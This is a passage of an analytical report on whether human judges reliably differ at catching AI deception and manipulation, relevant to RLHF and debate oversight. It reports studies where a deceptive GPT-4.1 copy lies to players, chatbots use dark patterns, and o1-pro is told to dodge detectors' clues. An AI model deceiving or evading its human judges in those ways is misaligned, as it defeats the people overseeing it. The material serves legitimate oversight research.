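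2. A judge with true accuracy p has a chance variance of p(1 − p) on each item. Averaged over all the judges, this comes to 0.57 × 0.43 − 0.0025 ≈ 0.243.
3. Averaging over 20 items divides the chance variance by 20, which leaves about 0.0121.
4. Reliability is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0121) ≈ 0.17.

Luck therefore accounts for about 83% of the variance in scores. If a judge scored 80%, the best guess at their true accuracy is only about 61%, which is the average score plus 17% of the difference between the judge's score and the average.

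Rearranging the formula gives the number of items n needed for a reliability of R:

$$n = \frac{R}{1 - R} \times \frac{0.243}{0.0025}$$

For a reliability of 0.8, a common target, R/(1 − R) is 4 and n is about 390. At three minutes per item, that is nearly 20 hours of testing for each judge. The answer depends heavily on how much people really differ:

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Reliability with 20 items | Reliability with 100 items | Items needed for 0.8 |
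|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 0.05 | 0.20 | about 1,560 |
| 5 points | 0.17 | 0.51 | about 390 |
| 10 points | 0.46 | 0.81 | about 94 |

Showing that judges differ takes much less testing than identifying the good ones. If judges' true abilities had a standard deviation of 5 points, their scores on 20 items would have a standard deviation of about 12.1 points, compared with 11.1 if everyone were equally able. With 400 judges, an estimate of the standard deviation of scores is typically off by about 0.4 points, so the difference would probably show. With 50 judges, the typical error is over a point, so the difference could easily be missed.

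These calculations assume that each judge gets a separate random selection from a large pool of items, that getting one item right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right, and that judges neither tire nor improve during the test. If all judges see the same items, none gets an easier set, so somewhat fewer items are enough. More items are needed if many share a source. Ten debates about one detective story provide much less information about a judge's ability than ten independent items, because a judge who misunderstands the story may get all ten wrong.

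A short test can also hide real differences. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work online in groups of three and then say whether each of their two teammates was an AI. Participants labelled 31.7% of AI teammates and 27.6% of human teammates as AI, giving a group d′ of 0.12, not significantly different from zero. The researchers also calculated a d′ for individual participants and concluded that the group average did not conceal a minority of skilled detectors.

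Two judgments per person can't support that conclusion. For someone who judged one AI and one human, d′ can only be −1.35, 0 or 1.35 after the half-a-hit correction. A person who could always tell would get the same score as someone who guessed right twice. The group average is more informative. If 10% of participants could always tell and the rest were guessing, the hit rate would exceed the false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points, but the actual gap was 4. A large skilled minority is therefore unlikely, but a small one, or slight ability in many people, would be hard to detect.

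### When some items are harder than others

Judges often see different items, and a score of 70% on easy ones may reflect less ability than 60% on hard ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical models common in educational testing, handles this by estimating judges' ability and items' difficulty together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a judge with ability θ gets an item of difficulty b right with probability

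$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for comparing two answers, except that here a judge competes against an item.

Suppose Leila gets 70% right on easy items (b = −1) and Sam gets 60% right on harder ones (b = 0.5). Solving the equation gives Leila an ability of −0.15 and Sam an ability of 0.91. On items of average difficulty (b = 0), Leila would be right about 46% of the time and Sam about 71%. The comparison only works if the two sets of items are linked, for example by other judges who saw both.

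The model suits the study of manipulation because it allows a judge to do worse than chance. A judge who knows nothing about a topic gets about half of the pairs right by guessing, but a judge who reliably falls for a tactic can get nearly all of them wrong.

A common extension gives each item a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the chance of being right rises with ability. It can reveal items that generally able judges get wrong more often than weak judges do. Such an item may have the wrong label or contain a trick that works best on able people, and developers would want to know about either.

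Tests still need to be long under item response theory. In the Rasch model, an item gives the most information about a judge who has a 50% chance of getting it right. Judges who average 57% are already close to that, so adjusting the items' difficulty would help little. Doubling the items' discrimination would help much more. It would widen a 5-point spread in true accuracy to about 10 points and cut the number of items needed for a reliability of 0.8 from about 390 to about 94.

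Models of this type do not always measure skill. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness. Their model describes the log-odds of a rater choosing one response over the next milder one as

$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

where θ is the hatefulness of comment n, δ the difficulty of survey question i, α the severity of rater j and τ the threshold for response k. Raters with a high severity need more evidence before they call something hateful. Severity is therefore close to the criterion in signal detection theory, and a ranking of raters by it would say nothing about who is right. A model of judges who flag single outputs needs two numbers for each judge, one for sensitivity and one for the criterion.

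### Whether judges know when they are right

Confidence ratings can make a judge's verdicts more useful. On their balanced test, Nadia and Tom were each right 70% of the time. Suppose Nadia says she is 70% sure of every verdict, while Tom says he is 90% sure of three verdicts in seven and 55% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Tom's ratings show which of his verdicts are more likely to be right.

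Meta-d′ measures this ability to tell one's own right verdicts from one's wrong ones. It is the d′ that would produce the judge's pattern of confidence if that confidence used all the information behind each verdict. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ adjusts for how hard the task was. A ratio of 1 means that the judge's confidence does use all that information, and Nadia's ratio is 0 because her confidence never varies. Estimating meta-d′ takes even more data than estimating d′, because it depends on comparing right verdicts with wrong ones, and a judge who is right 70% of the time makes only about six errors in 20 items.

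Judges' confidence also depends on the procedure. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy. They also remained more accurate with debate when the researchers discarded the least confident verdicts, whatever the cut-off. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate improved calibration on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. A developer should therefore compare judges' calibration only within one procedure, and preferably on the same items.

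*Can We Trust the Judge*, an essay by Andreea Zaman, proposes using these measures on debate judges. It addresses the worry that systematic human error is a weak point of debate, which AISI repeats in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Zaman suggests breaking each debate into smaller claims. The judge would rate the truth of each claim and give a confidence rating before picking a winner. Researchers could then calculate d′ and meta-d′ for each judge and see which claims caused the mistakes. A third AI system would warn the judge about claims likely to exploit human biases, or withhold those claims.

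The proposal includes no data, and Zaman is unsure how much such modelling would help alignment. Its main advantage is that a single debate would yield many observations instead of one. But claims in the same debate depend on each other, so 20 claims from one debate provide much less information about a judge than 20 separate debates. The proposed d′ also measures only how well a judge tells true claims from false ones, so a judge could do this perfectly and still be misled by the sleep-supplement answer, in which every claim was true.

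### Whether there is a right answer to detect

All of these measures of skill need a correct label for every item. Such labels are easy to assign for a tone in a noisy recording, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a compliment or a one-sided summary is manipulative. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, discuss the same difficulty with unfair AI outputs. They think signal detection theory still applies once researchers choose a standard of fairness. For manipulation, too, d′ would measure how well a judge applies a particular standard, and the ranking of judges could change if researchers chose another.

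Experimenters can avoid some of the disagreement by creating the manipulation themselves, as Liu and colleagues did when they rewrote one side of a debate, and labeling each text by how it was made. This works less well for the honest items, because a model can use a manipulative tactic without being told to. Some of the people who reported bias in the plain detective-story debates may have been right, but all their reports count as false alarms when d′ is calculated.

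Alternatively, experts can label the items. High agreement among them is reassuring but does not prove that the labels are sound, because experts who miss the same things will also agree. Sachdeva and Boudol found that AI raters largely agreed with each other on a question about violence, even though its response options did not work as an ordered scale.

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose 10% of the labels of each kind are wrong at random. Nadia's measured hit rate falls to 76% and her false-alarm rate rises to 44%, so her d′ drops from 1.10 to 0.86. Even a perfect judge would score only about 2.6. Random errors make every judge look worse and the test less reliable, but only systematic errors can favour one judge over another of equal ability. For example, if the experts fail to recognise a kind of manipulation and label it honest, a judge who does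 recognise it is marked as making a false alarm each time.

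## Whether people differ at catching human liars

Psychologists have studied how people judge human liars for much longer than how people judge AI. In a typical experiment, people watch short videos of strangers, known as *senders*, and say whether each one is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who worked in real time without special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

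Judges label 47% of lies as lies (the hit rate) and 39% of truthful messages as lies (the false-alarm rate). This gives the group a d′ of only about 0.20 and a criterion of about +0.18, meaning that judges lean towards belief. Even with an average this low, a few judges could be very good while many others are guessing.

### How much judges differ

Bond and DePaulo looked for unusually accurate judges in a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), which covered 247 samples. They estimated how much scores would vary by chance if everyone were equally able, and removed that from the observed spread. The remaining standard deviation in the percentage of lies detected was less than one point. The best judges scored no higher than luck would produce among equally able judges. If the true standard deviation in accuracy is one point, a test would need nearly 10,000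 items per judge to reach a reliability of 0.8.

The meta-analysis also estimated the reliability of four different scores, which Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, report as follows:

| Score | Coefficient alpha | Spearman–Brown coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| How often a judge is right | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| How often a judge believes senders | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| How often judges classify a sender correctly | 0.67 | 0.70 |
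| How often judges believe a sender | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Both coefficients estimate reliability from how well different parts of the data agree. The top two rows can be compared fairly because they describe the same verdicts by the same judges. People differ much more in how readily they believe others than in how well they tell lies from truths. The comparison with senders is less fair, because a sender's score usually averages over many judges, while a judge's score averages over only a few senders.

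On a 20-item test, a reliability of 0.13 would correspond to a true standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, which is a little more encouraging than a spread of under one point. But a skilled judge should do well on both lies and truths, and judges who were better at recognising lies were, if anything, slightly worse at recognising truths (a correlation of −0.09).

Law and colleagues thought that differences between judges might emerge if people could not understand senders' words and had to rely on voices and faces. They had 126 English-speaking students judge 12 people speaking German, and gave a similar test to 117 German speakers. They found no hidden talent for catching liars. The reliability of judges' accuracy was 0.15, compared with 0.94 for differences between senders, though having more than 100 judges per sender raises the second figure.

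### Difficult liars or difficult lies

The 2008 meta-analysis concluded that a verdict depends more on how credible the liar seems than on anything else. According to *Lie defectives*, a Science News article about the findings, some people are easy to read and others are hard.

More recent work has changed this picture. Many experiments include only one message from each sender, so they can't show whether a sender is generally easy to catch or just told one transparent lie. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, analysed more than 45,000 judgments of senders who each supplied several messages. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in whether a judgment was correct, but the senders made no detectable difference. Most of the 21% (16.8 points) came from whether the message was true, presumably because judges tend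 to believe messages and so get honest ones right more often. All other differences between messages explained only about 4 points.

A judge who happens to see easy messages will look skilled. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, note that accuracy far from the usual 54% occurs only in smaller experiments. Even with 500 judges, an experiment with four senders could produce a very different result with four other senders. *Deceptively simple* adds that researchers usually describe the lies they use only briefly and rarely publish examples, as if all lies were equally good.

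### The dispute over "wizards"

A tiny spread in accuracy does not rule out very rare talent. If one person in 1,000 were right 80% of the time and everyone else 54%, the standard deviation of accuracy would be only about 0.8 percentage points. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman claimed to have found such people and called them wizards. They tested thousands of people, looking for those who scored at least 80% on two or more of three tests. The average score on these tests was close to 50%. They reported 29 wizards in 2004, and the number later grew to 50.

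In *On Lie Detection "Wizards"*, Bond and Uysal (2007) objected that chance could explain these results. As a simplified example, suppose each test has ten videos and everyone guesses. Each person would have about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right on one test, and about a 0.9% chance of doing so on at least two of the three. About nine in every 1,000 guessers would then qualify. If there were also one real wizard per 1,000 people, the lucky guessers would outnumber the wizards by about nine to one.

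O'Sullivan replied that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented the selection procedure and had used a theoretical chance distribution instead of the real distribution of scores. Wizards were also more common in some groups than in others, with none among thousands of college students. This seems to count against luck as the explanation, since luck should not favour one profession over another. But if all those students had taken all three tests, guessing alone should have produced about nine wizards per thousand. Either most of the students took fewer tests, which would make the comparison between groups unfair, or scores varied less than guessing predicts, which would support O'Sullivan's reply.

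Retesting the apparent wizards is a better way to settle the question, because a lucky guesser would have only a 0.9% chance of qualifying again. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) (not the Charles Bond who worked with DePaulo and Uysal) showed students and law enforcement staff videos of paroled felons and assessed potential experts twice, using four tests. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who had been over 80% accurate in the first assessment. This is stronger evidence than a single high score, but it comes from only two people. Even if they are real exceptions, a developer might have to screen hundreds of people to find one.

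### Police and other professionals

People whose work involves liars do not seem to be much better than novices at catching them. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* cites an average accuracy of 54.51% for groups such as police, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.31% for novices. This difference of about one point is too small to justify hiring by profession.

Ekman and O'Sullivan had reported above-chance accuracy for a few groups, including US Secret Service agents. Charles Bond later accused them of scoring one study incompetently and suppressing data in another. In *Scoring and reporting* (2008), Ekman, O'Sullivan and Frank rejected both charges, which they thought rested mainly on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript. Whoever was right, a high average for one group in one study could reflect easy videos or luck, so the result needs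 to be replicated with videos of different people.

### Why accuracy stays near chance

Judges might do badly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. Many people wrongly say that liars avoid eye contact, for example. But Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) found considerable overlap between the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive and the behaviour that accompanies real lies, and concluded that the main problem is that the signs are weak. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about body language, because decades of research have not found a single reliable non-verbal sign of lying.

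Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory helps explain why people lean towards belief. He argues that people normally accept what others tell them without considering whether it is a lie. They start to doubt only when prompted, such as by an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. This works well in daily life because most statements are honest. At the accuracy rates that Bond and DePaulo found in 2006, people would be right about 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were true, compared with 54% when half are lies.

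Levine also thinks that laboratory tests are unrealistic because judges watch passively, whereas in real life people can ask questions and look for evidence. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes an experiment in which Levine's team gave 33 students a difficult quiz with cash prizes and a chance to cheat. An expert interviewer then questioned the students and judged all 33 correctly. This shows how much questioning can help, but it doesn't show that the interviewer had a rare ability, because other people might have done as well with the same questions and answers.

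Knowing the situation can help just as much. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who were told about senders' incentives to lie were almost perfect at detecting lies.

*Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) argues, more optimistically, that people consistently react to lies unconsciously, for example through bodily responses, and that their conscious judgments improve when the stakes are high or when accusing someone carries little social risk. Even if this is right, an unconscious reaction is useful for RLHF only if it changes the judge's verdict.

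### What carries over to AI output

Judges' scores cannot differ much when lies barely change a sender's behaviour, because even the best possible judge will score close to 50%. They also differ little when the evidence is overwhelming, as when judges knew the incentives, because almost everyone succeeds. Differences in ability should be easiest to see between these extremes. The video studies are therefore good evidence that people differ little at reading strangers' demeanour, but weak evidence about tasks with more informative clues.

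A game in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* offered such clues, because players could notice when a claim was improbable. In one experiment, roughly 90 players caught 36% of about 15 lies and wrongly suspected 15% of honest claims. Their average d′ was 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 on a test this short. As a rough estimate, then, perhaps half of the variance reflects real differences between players, far more than the 13% to 22% in Bond and DePaulo's table.

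Players who were better at spotting lies based their suspicions more on how surprising a claim was. This may not explain much about why they were better, because surprising claims were more likely to be lies and anyone who suspected the right claims would show the same pattern.

Demeanour is weak evidence of lying, but this doesn't matter for written AI arguments, which have no face or voice. Judges can inspect the content of these arguments, such as quotations, calculations and inferences, as often as they like. Law and colleagues cite research in which analysing the content of human statements raised accuracy to 71%. Some of those methods may not work on AI output, because human liars find it hard to invent details and keep them consistent, while a language model can produce fluent detail for a false answer as easily as for a true one.

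Whether judges can check facts depends on the task. A judge can look up a suspicious quotation if given the source passage, but otherwise can only consider how convincing it sounds, much like a person watching a video of a stranger. Time limits also make checking harder. Differences between judges are therefore more likely to appear when a developer gives them sources and enough time to use them.

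Incentives are less useful for judging AI than for judging people. Some people have a reason to lie and others do not, so a judge who knows their incentives can tell them apart. RLHF trains a model to win approval with all its outputs, honest or not, and both AI systems in a debate are trained to win. Knowing this may justify general suspicion, but it doesn't help a judge decide which output to reject.

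People may also be less inclined to believe an AI than another person, at least if their job is to look for flaws. Accusing a program of manipulation doesn't risk a friendship, which should make judges more accurate if ten Brinke and colleagues are right. But the lack of that risk could just make judges more suspicious of every output.

Lie-detection experiments also test only whether people can recognise statements that the sender knows to be false. They do not cover answers like the one about the sleep supplement, and a language model can mislead without the nervousness or effort that might give a human liar away. Even a proven wizard would have to show separately that they could catch this kind of manipulation.

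## Whether people differ at catching AI deception and AI-made content

In the detective game *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a person questions two copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, about an incident such as a hacked e-mail account. One copy is allowed to deceive and the other is instructed to tell the truth, and the player has to work out which is which. This is much closer to a judge's work than watching videos of human liars, because the deceiver is a language model and the clues are in its answers. Most studies that compare individuals, however, only test how well people recognise machine-made text or faces.

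### Questioning a deceptive chatbot

Players could ask each copy up to four questions, and neither copy saw the other's answers. The truthful copy and the deceiver both had instructions to persuade the player to shut down the other. The deceiver could choose when to lie, so no trick question was certain to expose it.

Candussio and colleagues set up the game on a shared computer at an Italian science festival for three days. Players finished 415 games and picked the deceiver in 235 (56.6%). If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 61%, so the players probably did better than guessing. But their d′ was only about 0.24, slightly above the 0.20 for people who watched human liars.

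Nothing the players tried clearly helped. Those who used all eight questions won 56.4% of their games, and most players asked both copies nearly the same questions, with no obvious benefit. Players who directly accused a copy won less often than those who did not (50.6% compared with 60.2%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already made up their minds and gave the deceiver an opportunity to deny everything convincingly, but a gap this size could also be due to chance.

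The answers did contain clues. The deceiver hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful copy, and replied with a question of its own about three times as often. It also wrote slightly less. A simple statistical classifier that used these three markers and a fourth, the use of ellipses, picked the deceiver in 75.6% of games.

A judge who used these clues could have scored at least 75%, so some players could have been much better than others, but this doesn't show that any were.

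The classifier also had an unfair advantage over the players. It learned from about 330 games in which it was given the answer before it was tested on the rest, whereas a player at a festival might never have seen a deceptive chatbot before. A simpler rule, to accuse whichever copy used fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time. That was only four percentage points better than the players, and the researchers already knew from the data that the deceptive copy tended to use fewer words. The markers may be specific to GPT-4.1 and these instructions. Hedging is a particularly awkward clue for a developer to rely on, because an honest model should hedge when it is unsure.

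The game can't show whether players differ in skill, because the researchers stored no player identities. If 13% of players could always spot the deceiver and the rest guessed, the group would win about 56.6% of its games. A group in which every player had a 56.6% chance of winning would have the same overall rate. If each record is a single win or loss by an unknown person, even thousands more games would not distinguish the two groups. Linking eight games to each player would, because about 1% of the equally able players would win all eight, compared with 13% of the mixed group.

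### Several manipulative conversations per person

Studies that show the same people many manipulative chatbot outputs, and then test them again on new ones, are rare if they exist at all. *AI Watchdog* (2026) comes fairly close. Each participant read 28 replies from an AI assistant, 10 of which contained a scripted "dark pattern", a trick for steering users' decisions. The researchers measured detection as well as compliance, which they defined as the share of steered decisions in which the participant chose the option the scenario favoured. They then gave participants two questionnaires to see whether personal traits were related to either measure.

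Ten manipulative replies are too few to rank people by, though. Someone who recognises half of such tricks in the long run would score 3 or lower, or 7 or higher, about a third of the time. Noticing one trick may also put a user on guard for the rest of the conversation. The experiment mainly compared warning systems, with 30 people in each condition, so a participant's score reflects the help they received as well as their ability. To find lasting differences, researchers would have to give the same people a second set of conversations under the same conditions.

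*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has a better measure of resistance. Participants discussed five questions with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, and the researchers recorded how far each participant's confidence moved towards that answer. Measuring this change makes it much easier to tell persuasion from prior agreement.

But five conversations are too few to measure an individual's ability well. If people's true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as in the earlier worked example, a five-item test would have a reliability of about 0.05. Participants also learned the correct answer after every conversation, and the researchers randomly assigned them to advisers that differed in helpfulness. By the fifth question, a participant could be judging the adviser's record instead of its argument. Someone whose adviser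 had been helpful would have good reason to trust it, and would look gullible if it then argued for a wrong answer.

### Recognising AI-written articles

Stronger evidence that people differ comes from tests in which they judge whether content is machine-made. These tests can show whether some people are much better than others at noticing subtle features of AI output, and whether that advantage lasts. But they don't measure the ability to detect manipulation, since an AI-written article can be honest and a human-written one can be manipulative. The skill they test would also be of no direct use in RLHF, where a machine wrote both of the answers the judge is comparing.

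Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, first asked five freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 60 articles. Half came from American publications such as National Geographic, and GPT-4o had written the other half to match their headlines. One freelancer, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did about as well.

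These five "experts" caught 93% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. The other four freelancers, who did not use language models for writing, caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 52%, for a d′ of about 0.1. They were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

Luck can't explain these scores, since even the lowest-scoring expert classified 54 of the 60 articles correctly, and someone guessing would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of doing as well. The result is also more convincing than the claims about lie-detection wizards because of how the researchers found the experts. The first stood out because of a high score, but the researchers chose the other four for their experience, which turned out to predict their scores. Nine people are too few to show how common the ability is. The study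 also can't separate the effect of practice from whatever leads someone to edit text for a living.

The experts then judged four more batches of 60 new articles each, which served as retests under changing conditions. They got no feedback on their mistakes. One batch came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another from GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing. The last two came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the final batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they relied on and told o1-pro to avoid those clues.

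The table gives the percentage of AI articles that each expert caught, with the percentage of human articles wrongly flagged in brackets.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
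| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |

Four of the five judges remained very good throughout, even when the model was given a list of their clues and told to avoid them. This is encouraging, although training a model against the judges would be a stronger test. The majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

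After three batches, Expert 3 had judged 96% of 180 articles correctly and was tied for second place, but their accuracy fell to 53% on the next 120. Expert 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Expert 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on a list of words that AI models overuse, had a milder version of the same problem with Claude's articles.

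The first three batches, 180 articles in total, were enough to rule out luck, but all the AI articles in them came from two models. The test therefore measured how well people recognised those models' writing patterns. That skill carried over to o1-pro for four experts but not for a fifth, and a developer could not have predicted from the first three batches which expert would fail.

### The AI Face Test

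Psychologists at Vanderbilt University built a test to compare how well people spot AI-generated faces. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025), 250 American adults saw 75 pairs of faces, each for a second and a half. One face in each pair was a real photograph and the other came from StyleGAN, an image generator. Participants had to pick the real one, so differences in how readily they suspected faces of being fake could not affect their scores.

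The test's reliability was 0.80, far above the 0.13 to 0.22 for judging human liars. When 100 of the participants took it again a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.70, or 0.88 after correcting for measurement error, which is good evidence that the differences last. But they saw the same pairs both times, so the retest can't show whether people who are good with these faces are also good with others. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) also tested people twice, using deepfake videos, but it gave corrective feedback in between, so any change in someone's rank would partly reflect how much they had learned.

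Chow and colleagues gave a 60-pair version to another 250 people, who averaged 64.6% with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. If this version was equally reliable, the standard deviation of true accuracy was about 9 points, compared with less than one point in the lie-detection meta-analysis. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested 136 people on only 20 real or synthetic images of legal evidence each. With 20 images, reliability would be only about one half even if the standard deviation of true accuracy were 10 points.

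Some of the spread in scores on the AI Face Test comes from how the test was designed. The researchers kept pairs that people who did well on the rest of the test tended to get right, and later dropped most of those that fewer than half of the participants got right. They also chose an older generator because they expected people to do so badly on newer faces that nobody would stand out. The result shows that people can differ a great deal on a well-built test, but they may differ less on images they happen to come across.

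Of the traits tested, the best predictor of a high score was general object recognition, the ability to tell similar-looking things apart. The test of this ability used made-up objects that no participant had seen before. Scores had almost no correlation with intelligence (0.08) or experience with AI (−0.03). People who were good at recognising faces scored higher, but face recognition added nothing to the prediction once object recognition was accounted for.

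In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*, Gauthier says she was surprised that even "technology training" did not help. But the study measured something less specific than training, using seven questions about matters such as how often participants used AI and how confident they were about spotting its output. Someone who chatted with an AI system every day could score highly without ever having examined a generated face. The freelancers in the study by Russell and colleagues had experience much closer to the task they were given, which may be why experience mattered there.

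Object recognition also predicts scores only weakly. Its correlation with scores was about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for 4% to 5% of the variation. A statistical model that allows for measurement error gives a larger share, 23% in the first study and 18.5% in the second. According to the paper's *Supplemental information*, the first study's estimate drops to 9% in the first 250 people tested, including 32 who had failed at least one attention check. The second study's estimate barely changed in the same comparison. Even the larger estimates leave most of the lasting differences unexplained, so a developer who wants people who are good at this task should test them on the task itself.

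Object recognition ability may remain relevant as generators improve. In the conference poster *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier (2026) reports that this ability also predicts how people judge faces made by ChatGPT-4o.

As in the detective game, a machine did much better than people with the same evidence, so the average person scored well below what the material allowed. When Chow and colleagues gave the 60 pairs to ChatGPT-4o, it got 56 right.

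### Super-recognisers

Another way to study the question is to test super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise human faces. Researchers identify them with other tests, then check whether they are also unusually good at spotting AI-generated faces. *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. Everyone judged 200 faces, half of them real, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*.

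BBC Science Focus's *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* reports that the super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%. The difference is 0.55 standard deviations, so if scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen super-recogniser would outscore a randomly chosen volunteer only about 65% of the time.

Scores varied more within the groups than between them. The 6.6-point gap between the groups equals 0.55 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 12 points, whereas luck alone would produce one of about 3.5 points on 200 faces. Some volunteers did better than some super-recognisers, and in UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), Dunn speculates that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" not yet identified. With this many faces per person, a very high score is unlikely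 to be luck. But as Expert 3 shows, a high score on one generator's output may be a poor guide to performance on another's.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used faces made with StyleGAN3, a more recent generator than the one Dunn and colleagues used. Before training, 63 super-recognisers judged 80 real and 80 AI faces one at a time. Their average d′ was 0.02, no better than guessing. Two control groups of about 60 people each averaged −0.49 and −0.47. All three groups had similar criteria, leaning towards calling faces real, so the super-recognisers' higher average was not just due to a greater readiness to call faces AI.

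People within each group also varied much more than chance would explain. The super-recognisers' d′ had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with the roughly 0.2 that chance would produce with 160 faces. Screening for face recognition selected a group with a higher average, but it did not account for most of the variation between individuals.

A negative d′ means that the controls noticed differences between the generated faces and the photographs but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Gray and colleagues attribute this to "AI hyperrealism", the tendency of generated faces to look more real than photographs. One explanation is that generated faces are unusually average, and people mistake this averageness for a sign of authenticity. The super-recognisers did better mostly because they were not misled, which resembles resistance to manipulation more than skill at recognising it.

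The same pattern appeared when Gray and colleagues showed new participants one real and one AI face side by side. Super-recognisers picked out the AI face 54% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, and both control groups picked it out 42% of the time. If a developer used these choices to train a reward model to prefer real faces, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the super-recognisers' choices would lead the model to score real faces about 0.16 higher than AI faces on average. The controls' choices would lead it to score AI faces about 0.32 higher, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

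## What explains the differences between judges

People with better object recognition tend to be better at spotting AI-made faces, and frequent users of language models tend to be better at spotting AI-written articles. Recognizing a bad argument probably depends on other factors, and researchers have looked at knowledge of the subject, prior beliefs, analytic thinking, familiarity with language models, trust in AI, and effort. Most of their evidence comes from people checking headlines, quiz answers or factual claims, so it applies better to detecting falsehoods than to detecting manipulation in general.

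### Traits and states

A judge may do well on a test because they are good at the task or because they slept well the night before. Psychologists call a lasting characteristic a trait and a temporary condition, such as fatigue, a state. Only traits justify selecting people, because a developer who hires the judges who did best on one day will need them on other days.

A long test does not separate traits from temporary states if judges take it in one sitting. Suppose that on any given day the standard deviation of judges' true accuracy is 5 percentage points, and that of the resulting variance of 25, 16 comes from traits and 9 from states that change daily. Even a test long enough to remove all luck would then correlate only 16/25 = 0.64 with an equally long test on another day. Adding items would not help, but spreading the test over four days would cut the state variance to 9/4 and raise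 the share of variance due to traits to 0.88.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) argues that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait, because people complied more on otherwise comparable tasks when a model's message claimed authority or appealed to emotion. This shows that the situation matters, but it is not evidence against stable differences between people, because a claim of authority could make everyone more compliant while the same people remain the most compliant.

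### Knowledge of the subject

A judge who already knows the answer can reject a persuasive argument for the wrong one without noticing its flaws. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspected that such prior knowledge explained some encouraging earlier results. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, and they partly credited strategies such as cross-examining the model.

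Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found the opposite pattern on a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. People who got a question right had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers), and those who asked it nothing did best. This fits a much simpler strategy of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accepting what the model says.

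Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose each question has two possible answers, a judge knows 20% of them, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the judge knows the answer. By guessing the rest, the judge alone would score 60%. By deferring to the model instead, the judge scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, which beats both the judge and the model. The gain over the model alone is

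$$k(1 - m)$$

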